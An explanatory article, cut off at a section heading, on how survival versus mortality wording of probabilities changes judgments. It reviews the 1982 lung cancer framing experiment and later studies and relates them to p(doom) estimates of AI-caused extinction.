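# Survival and mortality framing of probability statements about catastrophe

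## What are survival and mortality frames?

"A 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction" and "a 90 percent chance that it does not" express the same estimate, but people may react to them differently. Researchers have compared such wordings in medicine since 1982, and patients and physicians have often chosen differently depending on whether they read how many people live or how many die. The question for AI is whether someone who hears the first statement is more alarmed, or more willing to pay for precautions, than someone who hears the second.

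A survival frame describes a risk by the chance that people survive ("90 percent survive"), while a mortality frame describes the same risk by the chance that they die ("10 percent die"). When the risk is to humanity as a whole, the extinction frame takes the place of the mortality frame.

### Complements

In probability theory, the complement of an outcome is everything that is not that outcome. The outcome either happens or it doesn't, so if its probability is *p*, the probability of its complement is 1 − *p*. A listener can work out either number from the other, so both numbers give the same information about the event. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2008), in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, call statements of the two probabilities logically equivalent, meaning that each entails the other. For example, 20 percent of patients die within five years if and only if 80 percent are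 still alive after five years.

A survival frame and a mortality frame are equivalent only if the outcome in one is the exact negation of the outcome in the other. The negation of "AI causes human extinction" is "AI does not cause human extinction", which includes many futures, some of them terrible, so restating it as "humanity will be fine" changes the claim.

### Description invariance

Description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same choice. Hardly any decision theorists dispute it as an ideal. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists whose work started the research on framing, explained its standing by ranking the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Many theorists have given up the assumption that a chooser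 should ignore circumstances in which all the options turn out alike, and some have given up the assumption that preferences should never run in a circle. According to Tversky and Kahneman, everyone has kept invariance, usually without stating it. Theories of choice typically represent an option as a set of outcomes with a probability for each, which leaves out the wording.

Another, more practical argument is that people who respond to the wording can end up with less money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions side by side. In the first, 84 percent took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of $1,000. In the second, 87 percent took a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, the two popular choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones give a 25 percent chance of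 winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Yet 73 percent of the participants chose the worse combination and 3 percent chose the better one. When the researchers presented the gambles already combined, everyone picked the better one.

Sher and McKenzie object to the invariance principle as psychologists usually state it. A listener learns a sentence's content and also that the speaker chose it over an equivalent one. If speakers tend to choose one wording when they are hopeful and the other when they are worried, the choice is evidence, and a sensible listener may use it. On this view, invariance applies only when the two descriptions, including the speaker's choice of words, give the listener the same information relevant to the decision. So if people respond differently to different wordings, it takes further argument to show that the difference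 is irrational.

### Attribute framing and risky-choice framing

Experiments on equivalent wordings differ in structure, and much confusion in the early literature came from treating them as if they were all alike. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) sorts them into types, two of which matter for statements about catastrophe.

Attribute framing means describing one feature of something in positive or negative terms. In a standard example, from *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988), Levin and Gaeth had consumers rate ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". Consumers rated the beef more favorably with the "lean" label, but the difference was smaller once they had tasted the meat.

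Risky-choice framing describes the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) described a choice between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were the same for both groups, but only 22 percent of the second group took the certain one.

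The two types of framing have different predicted effects. In attribute framing, a positive label makes the thing it describes look better. In risky-choice framing, both options get the same kind of label, so neither gains from it directly. The label instead changes people's appetite for risk, so they favor the sure option when outcomes are described as gains and the gamble when they are described as losses.

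A bare probability of catastrophe looks much more like the beef example than like a risky choice. It describes one feature of a future with advanced AI, the chance that it ends in extinction. The listener judges how alarming that prospect is, without having to choose between a sure option and a gamble. This suggests that the survival frame will make the prospect sound better. The statement becomes part of a risky choice only when somebody ties it to policies, for instance by comparing the certain losses from a slowdown with the gamble of carrying on.

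Medical decisions fall between risky-choice framing and attribute framing. A patient choosing between two treatments is comparing options that differ in risk, as in the disease problem. But each treatment also has its own survival rate, which is an attribute like fat content, and often neither treatment has a certain outcome. In the experiment that began this line of work, which McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, surgery for lung cancer appealed more in the survival frame. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, point out that this runs against the usual risky-choice pattern. Surgery carried the immediate risk of death, so positive wording should have made it less appealing. Attribute framing more easily explains the direction of the result, because surgery's weakness is the risk of dying during the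 operation, and the survival frame makes that risk look smaller.

Another kind of framing involves stressing different facts, such as presenting aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a government expense. Description invariance does not apply here because the descriptions are not equivalent.

### How a framing experiment works

In the standard experiment, the researcher writes two versions of a text that differ only in the frame, shows each participant just one of them, chosen at random, and asks everyone the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, temperament, knowledge and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. Psychologists call this a between-subjects or between-group design.

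The framing effect is the difference between the proportions of people who choose the same option in each frame. Macchi and Zulato, for example, gave 150 students in Milan the lung cancer problem in one frame or the other. In the survival frame 81.3 percent chose surgery, compared with 20.0 percent in the mortality frame. This difference of 61.3 percentage points is unusually large. In the disease problem the difference was 50 points.

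A framing effect in this sense can occur without changing which option most people prefer. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives a hypothetical example with 30 people in each group. Ten people (33 percent) choose the sure option when the outcomes are described as gains, and three (10 percent) choose it when they are described as losses. The 23-point difference is statistically significant, but most people in both groups prefer the gamble. This is a framing effect, though it is debatable whether it supports a theory that predicts caution about gains.

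The experiment shows that some people would have answered differently had they read the other version. It cannot identify which people, because each participant answers only once.

To find them, a researcher has to give both versions to the same person, which psychologists call a within-subjects design. Participants might recognize the question and repeat their first answer to look consistent, so researchers have tried to disguise the repetition with unrelated questions or a delay. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002), for example, held two sessions a week apart for their 102 participants. Such precautions may be unnecessary, because *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018) reports three experiments that found both attribute and risky-choice effects without any disguise or delay. Kahneman and Tversky had noticed something similar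 in the disease problem. People who saw that their two answers conflicted were puzzled, and even after rereading the problem they wanted both to keep their answers and to be consistent.

Asking one person two questions in turn differs from putting both wordings in a single description ("85% lean, 15% fat") and asking for one answer. *Double Attribute Frames* calls the combined version a double frame and notes that research on attribute framing had left it out. For public statements about AI, the between-group design is probably closest to ordinary life, since someone reading a headline usually sees one wording and has no reason to look for the other.

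### p(doom)

In discussions of AI, people usually call the probability in these frames p(doom), informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People differ on which outcomes they count as doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilization among the usual meanings. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found that some people mean only extinction while others include a loss of human control over society. Two people who both say 10 percent may therefore have different events in mind, and the remaining 90 percent would then cover different outcomes too.

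The larger contrast with medicine is where the number comes from. A surgical death rate is based on a count of past patients. If 10 of the last 100 died, the other 90 lived, and the hospital has records of both groups. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call such a body of past cases a reference class, and give the example of an insurer who estimates one driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. They find no reference class for extinction caused by AI, and nothing like the physical reasoning that lets scientists extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones. That leaves personal judgment, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites published estimates that run from effectively zero to 99 percent.

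Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such figures. Their narrower point about where the figures come from does not depend on that conclusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which treats p(doom) as a serious measure, also says that no standard method exists for calculating it. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but thinks a single probability hides too much. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes dividing an expert's view into three shares that add up to 100 percent: certainty that catastrophe will come, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert with shares of 25, 75 and 0 percent would report a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. So would an expert with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 percent, because in both cases the evidence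 against catastrophe is three times as strong as the evidence for it.

In the survival frame, both experts can truthfully say that there is a 75 percent chance of no catastrophe, but from the second expert this sounds like an assurance for which there is almost no evidence. The extinction frame has the same problem in the other direction, since "a 25 percent chance of catastrophe" suggests more evidence of danger than the second expert has. A death rate drawn from a long surgical record is much less likely to mislead in this way, because the survivors in the record are evidence for the survival rate.

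Because a p(doom) is not based on a count, wording can also affect the number itself. The number of patients who died last year does not depend on how a question is phrased, but people often put a number on p(doom) only when somebody asks for one. People asked how likely extinction is might give answers inconsistent with those of people asked how likely humanity is to avoid it. Researchers call asking for such a number elicitation. The medical experiments do not test its effects, because the experimenter supplies the number and the participant only reacts to it.

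## What did the 1982 lung cancer experiment find?

In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil of Harvard University and three colleagues, including Amos Tversky, asked 1,153 people to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. In the best-documented version of the problem, 82 percent of those who read how many patients live chose surgery, compared with 56 percent of those who read how many die.

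### The earlier work on patients' preferences

The experiment grew out of a dispute about how to choose the best treatment. Physicians usually compared treatments by five-year survival rate or life expectancy. Pauker and McNeil (1981) objected that both measures ignore the patient's preferences. Two patients with the same prognosis can reasonably disagree about whether to accept some danger now for better odds later.

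According to O'Brien's review of clinical risks, *What Are My Chances Doctor?* (1986), the best surgical results for lung cancer at the time gave a five-year survival rate of 33 percent, compared with 21 percent for radiation. But about 10 percent of surgical patients died from the operation, and surgery's survival rate overtook radiation's only after about two years. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them strongly averse to any risk of immediate death. Combining these attitudes with the survival data, they concluded that several of the patients would do better with radiation, even though surgery offered the longer life expectancy.

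This approach assumes that a physician can learn a patient's attitude to risk by asking about it. If the answer depends on how the physician describes the risk, the approach is less reliable.

### What the participants read

*On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* covers three groups: 238 clinic patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Participants learned what happens to 100 people who have each treatment, in either the survival frame or the mortality frame. Tversky and Kahneman later printed both versions, with these figures:

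| Out of 100 patients | Surgery, survival frame | Surgery, mortality frame | Radiation, survival frame | Radiation, mortality frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 90 live | 10 die | all live | none die |
| By the end of one year | 68 alive | 32 dead | 77 alive | 23 dead |
| By the end of five years | 34 alive | 66 dead | 22 alive | 78 dead |

For surgery, "during treatment" includes the recovery period after the operation. The figures are in cumulative format, which means that each total includes the earlier ones: the 32 deaths by the end of the first year include the 10 from the operation. (Some later researchers think that participants misread these totals.)

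Surgery kills 10 patients almost at once, and radiation kills none. Over the rest of the first year the two treatments are nearly level, with 22 further deaths after surgery and 23 after radiation, so surgery's whole disadvantage at one year comes from the operation. Between the first and fifth years another 34 surgical patients die, compared with 55 radiation patients, which leaves surgery with 12 more survivors. Surgery is the better choice for someone who cares most about being alive in five years, and radiation for someone who cares most about the coming year, perhaps to see a child married. Since neither choice is a mistake, the researchers could not have marked any single answer wrong. The evidence of a problem is that the groups' choices differed even though they had the same facts.

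Besides changing the frame, the researchers told some participants which treatment was surgery and which was radiation, and showed others only the outcomes. They gave the outcomes either as cumulative figures or as life expectancy, the average number of years that patients live. In all three groups, surgery was more attractive when the treatments were named and when the outcomes were given as life expectancy.

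Neither result conflicts with description invariance, because in both cases the descriptions differ in content. The word "surgery" carries information that the numbers leave out. A participant might believe that cutting a tumor out is more thorough, or might have a relative who recovered well from an operation. Life expectancy also adds information, since nobody can work it out from the numbers alive on three dates. But because it is an average, it doesn't show the deaths during surgery, which the patients of 1978 most wanted to avoid.

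### How many chose surgery

Tversky and Kahneman give the results for participants who saw the cumulative figures with the treatments named:

| Frame | Participants | Chose surgery | Chose radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 247 | 82% | 18% |
| Mortality | 336 | 56% | 44% |

The framing effect was 26 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 8 points only one time in 20. A majority chose surgery in each frame, but the gap implies that at least about a quarter of participants would have chosen differently under the other wording.

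Tversky and Kahneman give no percentages for the separate groups, but they report that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, or among business students with a good knowledge of statistics, than among clinic patients. This is probably the most troubling part of the result for medicine, because a patient who worries about being swayed by the wording would naturally turn to a physician for help.

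Other accounts of the experiment give different numbers. In Macchi and Zulato, 75 percent of participants chose surgery in the survival frame and 58 percent in the mortality frame. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the framing effect in younger and older adults' medical decision making*, reports that 25 and 42 percent chose radiation, which is the same result. These figures probably pool several versions of the problem. Tversky and Kahneman's percentages, 82 and 56, cover only 583 of the 1,153 participants. Adding people who saw unnamed treatments would lower surgery's share, as the drop from 82 to 75 percent suggests. It should have lowered the share in the mortality frame too, but that share is slightly higher, at 58 percent instead of 56. The most likely reason is that the pool also includes choices based on life expectancy, which favored surgery. If so, the pooled effect of 17 points averages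 results from quite different descriptions, unlike the 26-point effect, which comes from one known version.

*Puzzle*, a short teaching piece, reports a third pair of figures, with 84 percent of participants choosing surgery in the survival frame and 50 percent in the mortality frame. It describes the participants as surgeons but doesn't identify the study or the version of the problem. A 34-point gap among physicians would fit Tversky and Kahneman's remark that physicians were no less affected than patients. The figures of 82 and 56 percent are still safer to rely on because their source and condition are clear.

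O'Brien gets the design wrong. In his account, participants compared a treatment with 90 percent survival at one year to another with 10 percent mortality at one year, and consistently preferred the first. In the actual experiment, the 90 and the 10 referred to the treatment period, and each participant saw both treatments described in the same frame. The difference matters because a person who sees "90 percent survive" next to "10 percent die" has a good chance of noticing that they mean the same thing, and the 1982 participants weren't shown the two together.

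### The researchers' explanation

McNeil and her colleagues thought that the risk of dying in the operation was the most noticeable drawback of surgery, and that its apparent size depended on the frame. In the mortality frame, choosing radiation over surgery reduces immediate deaths from 10 to 0 per 100 patients. In the survival frame, the same choice raises the number of immediate survivors from 90 to 100. The researchers believed that the change from 10 to 0 looks larger, even though both changes involve ten patients.

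This is plausible because switching to radiation eliminates all of the immediate deaths but adds only 11 percent to the number of immediate survivors. A reader who judges by proportions will be more impressed by the drop in deaths than by the rise in survivors, even though both changes involve the same number of patients.

At five years, surgery has 55 percent more survivors than radiation (34 compared with 22) but only 15 percent fewer deaths (66 compared with 78). So the survival frame may have helped surgery in two ways, by making its early disadvantage look smaller and its late advantage look larger. Tversky and Kahneman mention only the early deaths. The experiment can't separate the two possible effects, because the frame changed at all three dates together. Separating them would require changing the wording at only one date.

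Tversky and Kahneman also describe two ways people could have avoided the effect. They could have converted every description into one standard form, such as survival rates, before choosing, much as human vision makes a white circle still look round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. The conversion only required subtracting from 100, but the results indicate that many participants did not do it or did not act on it. Alternatively, they could have weighted each probability in proportion to its size, so that a difference of ten people would count the same anywhere on the scale.

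All of this is an interpretation of the choices. The percentages show that the wording mattered, but not which numbers people compared or how large the differences seemed to them. O'Brien quotes the researchers as calling the effect a "cognitive illusion", which is a label for an error, not an explanation of how it comes about.

### Imagined illness and personal risk

The treatment choices in the experiment were hypothetical. The same research group had already faced an objection to using hypothetical choices in an earlier study. In *Speech and survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) asked 37 healthy firefighters and managers about cancer of the larynx, for which surgery gives a better chance of survival than radiation but takes away normal speech. About a fifth preferred radiation, accepting a lower chance of survival to keep their voices. In February 1982, three months before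 the lung cancer results appeared, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter under the same title objecting that people who have such a disease are often anxious or depressed, which affects their decisions.

The objection also applies, with less force, to the lung cancer experiment, in which people only imagined having the illness. This makes it hard to infer what share of real patients would choose surgery. It is less of a problem for the comparison between frames, because people in both frames imagined the same illness. The size of the effect outside the experiment remains uncertain. Fear might make the word "die" more powerful, but a real patient can reread the figures, question the physician and talk the decision over at home, and any of these might bring the other description to mind. The physicians also answered as imaginary patients, so their choices are only indirect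 evidence about the advice they would give.

The experiment also lacked a neutral description. Every participant who saw the cumulative figures read about either living or dying, so there is no baseline for judging whether the survival frame made people too confident or the mortality frame made them too fearful. The researchers' suggestion that awareness of the effect could reduce bias and improve medical decisions is reasonable, but they did not test whether a warning helps.

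Applying the result to AI risk requires further assumptions. One is that the effect does not depend on a risk falling to zero. Radiation eliminated the immediate danger, and the researchers explain the effect by the contrast between some deaths and none. A policy that lowered the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent would offer no such contrast, and the experiment did not include a comparison of that kind.

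The other difference is who is at risk. The participants thought about their own deaths, using figures that described 100 separate patients, and in the survival frame they could picture themselves among the 90 who survive the operation. With a 10 percent chance of human extinction, either everyone dies or the extinction does not happen, so there is no group of 90 survivors for the listener to imagine joining.

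## Has the medical result held up?

The result has held up for imagined choices about surgery. Researchers have repeated the comparison many times since 1982, and people have usually chosen surgery more often after reading how many patients live than after reading how many die. There is little evidence about real patients, and the results for physicians conflict. Researchers also disagree about why the lung cancer problem produces such a large effect, because many people who read the mortality frame seem to count some of the deaths more than once.

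### Reviews of the experiments

In 2003 Australian researchers reviewed 40 experiments on the framing of health decisions, 24 on treatment, 11 on health behavior and 5 on immunization. In the experiments on surgery, people in the survival frame were 1.51 times as likely to choose it as people in the mortality frame (95 percent confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). So if half of the people in the mortality frame chose surgery, about three quarters of those in the survival frame would. In the best-documented percentages from 1982, 82 percent chose surgery in the survival frame and 56 percent in the mortality frame. That is a ratio of 1.46, so the original effect was about average.

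The frame had a less obvious effect on decisions about immunization and health behavior. The effect was also less convincing in well-designed studies and in studies where participants faced a real decision. When better studies find smaller effects, the overall average is probably too high.

*Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, a review by Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical research, comes to a more skeptical conclusion. The reviewers searched for studies up to October 2007 and found 35, with 16,342 participants. Eleven studies of attribute framing measured how persuasive people found a positive or negative description, such as a chance of surviving cancer or of dying from it. On average, the positive wording was more persuasive by 0.07 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. The confidence interval ran from −0.23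 to 0.37, so the true average effect could be modest in either direction. Only one study of attribute framing measured behavior, and it found a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. The reviewers concluded that framing may have little if any consistent effect on behavior.

The two reviews are compatible. The Australian ratio comes from one kind of choice, in which an early risk of death counts against surgery. Cochrane's averages cover messages about screening, prevention and treatment, and the results varied between studies in ways the reviewers could not explain. An average near zero can mean that framing had no effect in most studies, or that it had effects in different directions. The surgery result does not show that a survival frame makes every risk more acceptable. This matters for AI because someone who hears only a probability of catastrophe is not deciding whether to have an operation.

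Both reviews depend on reported experiments, and journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds a difference than one that doesn't, which inflates the average effect. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, estimated this bias in related research on moral judgments about options described as saving or losing lives. They collected 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In those where each person saw only one frame, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, and it fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias.

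McDonald and colleagues left out decisions about one's own treatment, so their correction does not apply directly to the lung cancer problem. They did include medical decisions made on behalf of other people. Choosing an AI policy is also a decision on behalf of others, so their smaller figure may be a better guide to it than the surgery experiments.

### Screening decisions and prognoses

The largest difference outside the surgery experiments comes from *Survival or Mortality* (Veldwijk, Essers and colleagues, 2016). The study used a discrete choice experiment, a method for working out what people value from a series of choices between options with varying features. A representative sample of Dutch people aged 55 to 65 made nine choices about genetic screening for colorectal cancer. The options varied in four attributes, one of which was the chance of surviving the cancer or, in the other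 version of the questionnaire, the chance of dying from it.

In the survival version, 56 percent of respondents ranked survival as the most important attribute, while only 8 percent of those given the mortality version ranked mortality first. People who read about survival were also more likely to choose based on that attribute alone, regardless of the other three. The frame changed the estimated importance of every attribute, including those worded the same in both versions.

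The direction of this result is surprising. If the word "dying" simply made a risk more frightening, mortality should have mattered more to people than survival. McNeil and her colleagues thought the lung cancer result arose because a drop in deaths looks larger than an equal rise in survivors. If that explanation applies beyond risks that fall to zero, mortality should again have mattered more. The Dutch experiment is good evidence that wording matters, but it gives little support to the common assumption that negative wording always has more force.

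Some experiments have found no difference. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (2020) reports an experiment in which 91 students read short summaries of medical evidence, with the numerical results in either positive or negative terms. The two groups gave similar ratings of how well the treatments worked and how ready they would be to use them, and they understood the summaries about equally well. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as that in the lung cancer problem.

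A more recent trial, *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents* (2024), showed 220 participants two videos about the outlook for a very premature baby, one framed optimistically and the other pessimistically. The optimistic version was preferred by 89.1 percent, but anxiety rose by about the same amount whichever video came first, from an average score of around 7 to around 13. This shows that a strong preference for hopeful wording is a poor guide to how anxious people feel after hearing the news. The trial did not include a treatment decision, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the surgery results.

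### Patients and physicians

Most participants in these experiments imagined being ill. *A systematic review of the effects of positive versus negative framing* covers 12 studies of cancer treatment decisions and reports a consistent effect among people without cancer. For cancer patients, the reviewers found too little evidence to say whether a robust effect exists.

Some evidence suggests that experience makes people less responsive to the frame. Woodhead gave a version of the lung cancer problem to 61 adults aged 65 and over. Those who had received or provided care, and those who knew somebody with cancer, were less likely to show the effect. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (2020) summarizes a later study by Woodhead, in which the frame made a difference among participants who based their decision on the figures in the problem instead of their own experience.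 This is plausible, because someone who watched a relative recover from an operation can base a choice on more than the numbers. If experience does weaken the effect, the wording may matter more for AI risk than for cancer, since nobody has experience of human extinction to draw on.

The physicians in the 1982 experiment were as susceptible to framing as the patients, but later evidence on doctors is less clear. In 1999 some of the same Australian researchers reviewed 12 articles on how framing affects doctors' opinions or intended practice, and only four compared positive with negative wording. In simple clinical scenarios, doctors thought better of a treatment when its results were worded positively. The effect shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when doctors had more clinical experience, already held a view of the treatment or were considering one that could cause harm. None of the studies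 measured what doctors did with real patients. A later survey in Geneva found similar framing bias in doctors and recently hospitalized patients, according to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011).

The clearest exception is in Roswarski's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *Human decision-making in medicine*. Roswarski gave 190 physicians and 145 psychology students a lung cancer problem modeled on the original, except that each description contained both the cumulative figures and the life expectancy. The frame affected the students' choices but not the physicians'. The physicians' choices also differed significantly from those of the physicians in 1982.

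These physicians' susceptibility to framing varied with the case, as the 1999 review would suggest. In another of Roswarski's scenarios, they showed the usual framing effect when the patients had hemophilia, but none when the patients used intravenous drugs. Expertise may therefore reduce the effect in some discussions of AI risk, but a technical audience may still respond differently to the two wordings.

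### Adding up the deaths

Macchi and Zulato accept that the wording of the lung cancer problem changes people's choices, but they dispute the usual explanation. They believe the mortality frame misleads people about how many patients die, so the two groups are in effect choosing between different treatments.

The problem comes from the cumulative format, which lists deaths after surgery as 10, then 32, then 66. People normally expect each part of a message to add something new, so a reader may take 32 and 66 as further deaths instead of running totals. Macchi and Zulato base this explanation on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners interpret speech by assuming that the speaker is being informative and relevant.

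A reader who makes this mistake and adds the figures gets the following totals:

| Deaths per 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct total after five years | 66 | 78 |
| Total if the reader adds all three figures | 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 | 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 |

Surgery leads to 12 fewer deaths than radiation over five years, but to 7 more on the mistaken totals. Those totals remove surgery's only advantage, so choosing radiation becomes sensible. The mistake also raises surgery's apparent death count at one year from 32 to 42, while radiation's stays at 23.

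Readers are unlikely to make this error with the survival frame. Its figures for surgery fall from 90 to 68 to 34, so a reader can easily see that the 68 are among the 90 and that adding the figures makes no sense. The two frames are logically equivalent, but the mortality frame is easier to misunderstand.

Macchi and Zulato recruited equal numbers of medical students, statistics students and students of other subjects for their first study in Milan, which produced the 61-point framing effect. The effect was significant in all three groups, including the statistics students, who might have been expected to recognize a running total. The students' comments showed that some were adding up figures that were already cumulative. One got totals of 108 and 101, objected that this was impossible with 100 patients, and chose radiation anyway. Another added the figures and believed that surgery caused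 the most deaths.

The researchers then tested a correction on 180 other students. Half read the cumulative version, and the rest read a corrected one. Its mortality frame listed only new deaths: 10 during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. Its survival frame added "of these" to make clear that the later survivors belonged to the earlier group.

A third study, with 430 Italians recruited online, used only the mortality frame. It added an interval format, which gives the number of deaths in each period, such as the 22 between treatment and one year. The researchers also asked whether the numbers in the problem were correct. The results of the two studies were as follows:

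| Format | Chose surgery, study 2, survival frame | Chose surgery, study 2, mortality frame | Chose surgery, study 3, mortality frame | Said the numbers were wrong, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 64.4% | 22.2% | 17.0% | 51.8% |
| New deaths ("22 more") | 73.3% | 71.1% | 68.5% | 11.4% |
| Interval | not tested | not tested | 59.1% | 10.7% |

In study 2, the correction cut the framing effect from 42.2 percentage points to 2.2. The share of people choosing surgery rose by 49 points in the mortality frame and by 9 points in the survival frame. This is what one would expect if only the people reading about deaths had misunderstood the figures.

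The reasons participants gave in study 3 also fit. Of the 117 people who chose radiation in the cumulative format, 53 cited its long-term results, which are actually worse. Another 44 mentioned the short term, which is a good reason to choose it. When the figures listed only new deaths, just 47 people chose radiation, and 32 of them gave the short-term reason, so most of this group understood radiation's advantage.

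Experiments with a third group that reads both wordings give the result some independent support. Seeing both survival and mortality figures gives readers a way to check their understanding, though it is not the neutral baseline that the 1982 experiment lacked. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (2013), people who read both sets of probabilities, or only the survival probabilities, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who read only the mortality probabilities. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a similar pattern in a choice between a more effective, more toxic treatment and a milder one, where the group that saw only deaths again differed from the other two.

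People may understand mortality figures less well than survival figures. In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) gave graphs about preventive surgery to 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. The graphs showed survival curves, mortality curves or both. After a practice exercise, participants answered questions about points on the curves and the differences between them. Those who saw only mortality curves were significantly less accurate than the other two groups. Woodhead lists this among the studies in which the frame also affected the choice of treatment. However, Cochrane cites one study of attribute framing in which people understood the negative wording better, so mortality figures are not always harder to follow. A mortality curve shows a rising total, which may be harder to read than a single figure.

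### How much of the effect is misreading?

Misreading convincingly explains much of what happened in Milan, though there are reasons to be cautious about the data from there. It explains the medical literature as a whole less convincingly.

The 2.2-point effect in study 2 comes from two groups of only 45 students each, so it is compatible with anything from an effect of about 16 points in the opposite direction to one of about 21 points in the usual direction. An effect of 42 points lies far outside that range, which is enough to show that the format matters. But the result cannot show that the effect vanishes once people understand the figures, because the range includes 17 points, the pooled figure from 1982.

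Study 3 had a more varied sample, with an average age of 29, though four fifths of the participants were women. Its results suggest that noticing a problem with the numbers does not fully explain why people chose radiation. In the cumulative format, about 73 of 141 people said the numbers were wrong. Even if all 73 chose radiation, so did at least 44 of the 68 who saw nothing wrong, or 65 percent. When the problem listed only new deaths, 32 percent chose radiation. The people who saw nothing wrong may have misread the figures without realizing it, a possibility Macchi and Zulato raise. Or the larger numbers in the cumulative format may have put people off surgery in some other way. The researchers also warn that people may invent reasons for a choice after making it, and they call their explanation one of several possible interpretations.

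The misreading was probably less common in 1982. In the best-documented version of the original problem, 56 percent of people in the mortality frame chose surgery, compared with 17 to 22 percent in the three Italian studies. If the American participants had added up the deaths as often as the Italians seem to have done, far fewer of them should have chosen surgery. The Italians read a translation, which may have made the running totals harder to recognize.

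The interval format offers a more direct test. It has no running totals, so if misreading is the whole story, the framing effect should disappear. The results conflict:

- Tengs (1987), in a master's thesis with experiments on 123 and 68 people, found a framing effect in the cumulative format but not in the interval format, according to Macchi and Zulato. In the mortality frame, 62 percent chose surgery when they read the interval figures, close to the 59.1 percent in study 3.
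- Woodhead found the effect in the interval format among both younger and older adults. Of the younger group, 81.3 percent chose surgery in the survival frame and 43.8 percent in the mortality frame. Of the older group, 71.4 and 28.6 percent did.
- Macchi and Zulato report that Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, also found the effect with intervals, though Woodhead describes an earlier study by Mashat (2004) that found it only with cumulative figures.

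Woodhead's groups had only 14 to 16 people in each frame. Combined, 23 of 30 people chose surgery in the survival frame and 11 of 30 in the mortality frame, a difference of 40 percentage points that is hard to attribute to chance. The order of the questions is a more serious weakness. Everyone answered the cumulative version first and then the interval version in the same frame, so a participant who misread the cumulative figures might have repeated the same choice.

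This could explain the younger adults' answers, because their framing effect was 37.5 points in both formats. It cannot easily explain the older adults' answers, because they had almost no earlier difference to carry over. In the cumulative format, 53.3 percent of them chose surgery in the survival frame and 53.8 percent in the mortality frame. Their effect appeared only when the format became easier to understand, and the misreading explanation predicts the opposite. Macchi and Zulato did not test the survival frame with intervals, so the question remains unresolved. A larger experiment that gives each person only one frame and one format could settle it.

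The strongest evidence that misreading does not fully explain the framing effect comes from problems with no figures to add up. The Dutch respondents saw a chance of surviving cancer or of dying from it, not a growing count of deaths, and the frame still changed what mattered to them. *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* reports significant effects among 500 undergraduates for all five types of framing, including descriptions that give a single figure. The labels in the ground beef experiment also gave single figures.

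Researchers have recently looked for a similar flaw in the disease problem, where people choose between a sure option and a gamble. The usual wording of the sure option, "200 people will be saved," leaves out the other 400, while the description of the gamble includes both outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, traced part of the framing effect to this mismatch. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, then repeated the work with a sample of 1,697 people that closely matched US census data. Of these, 477 chose between completely described options, and the frame still affected their choices.

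This evidence is about risky-choice framing, so it does not show what would happen with a lung cancer problem that nobody misread. A flaw in a well-known problem inflated the effect, and some of the effect remained when researchers removed the flaw. The medical studies suggest a similar pattern for the lung cancer problem, but how much of the effect would remain is still uncertain.

### Probabilities of catastrophe at several dates

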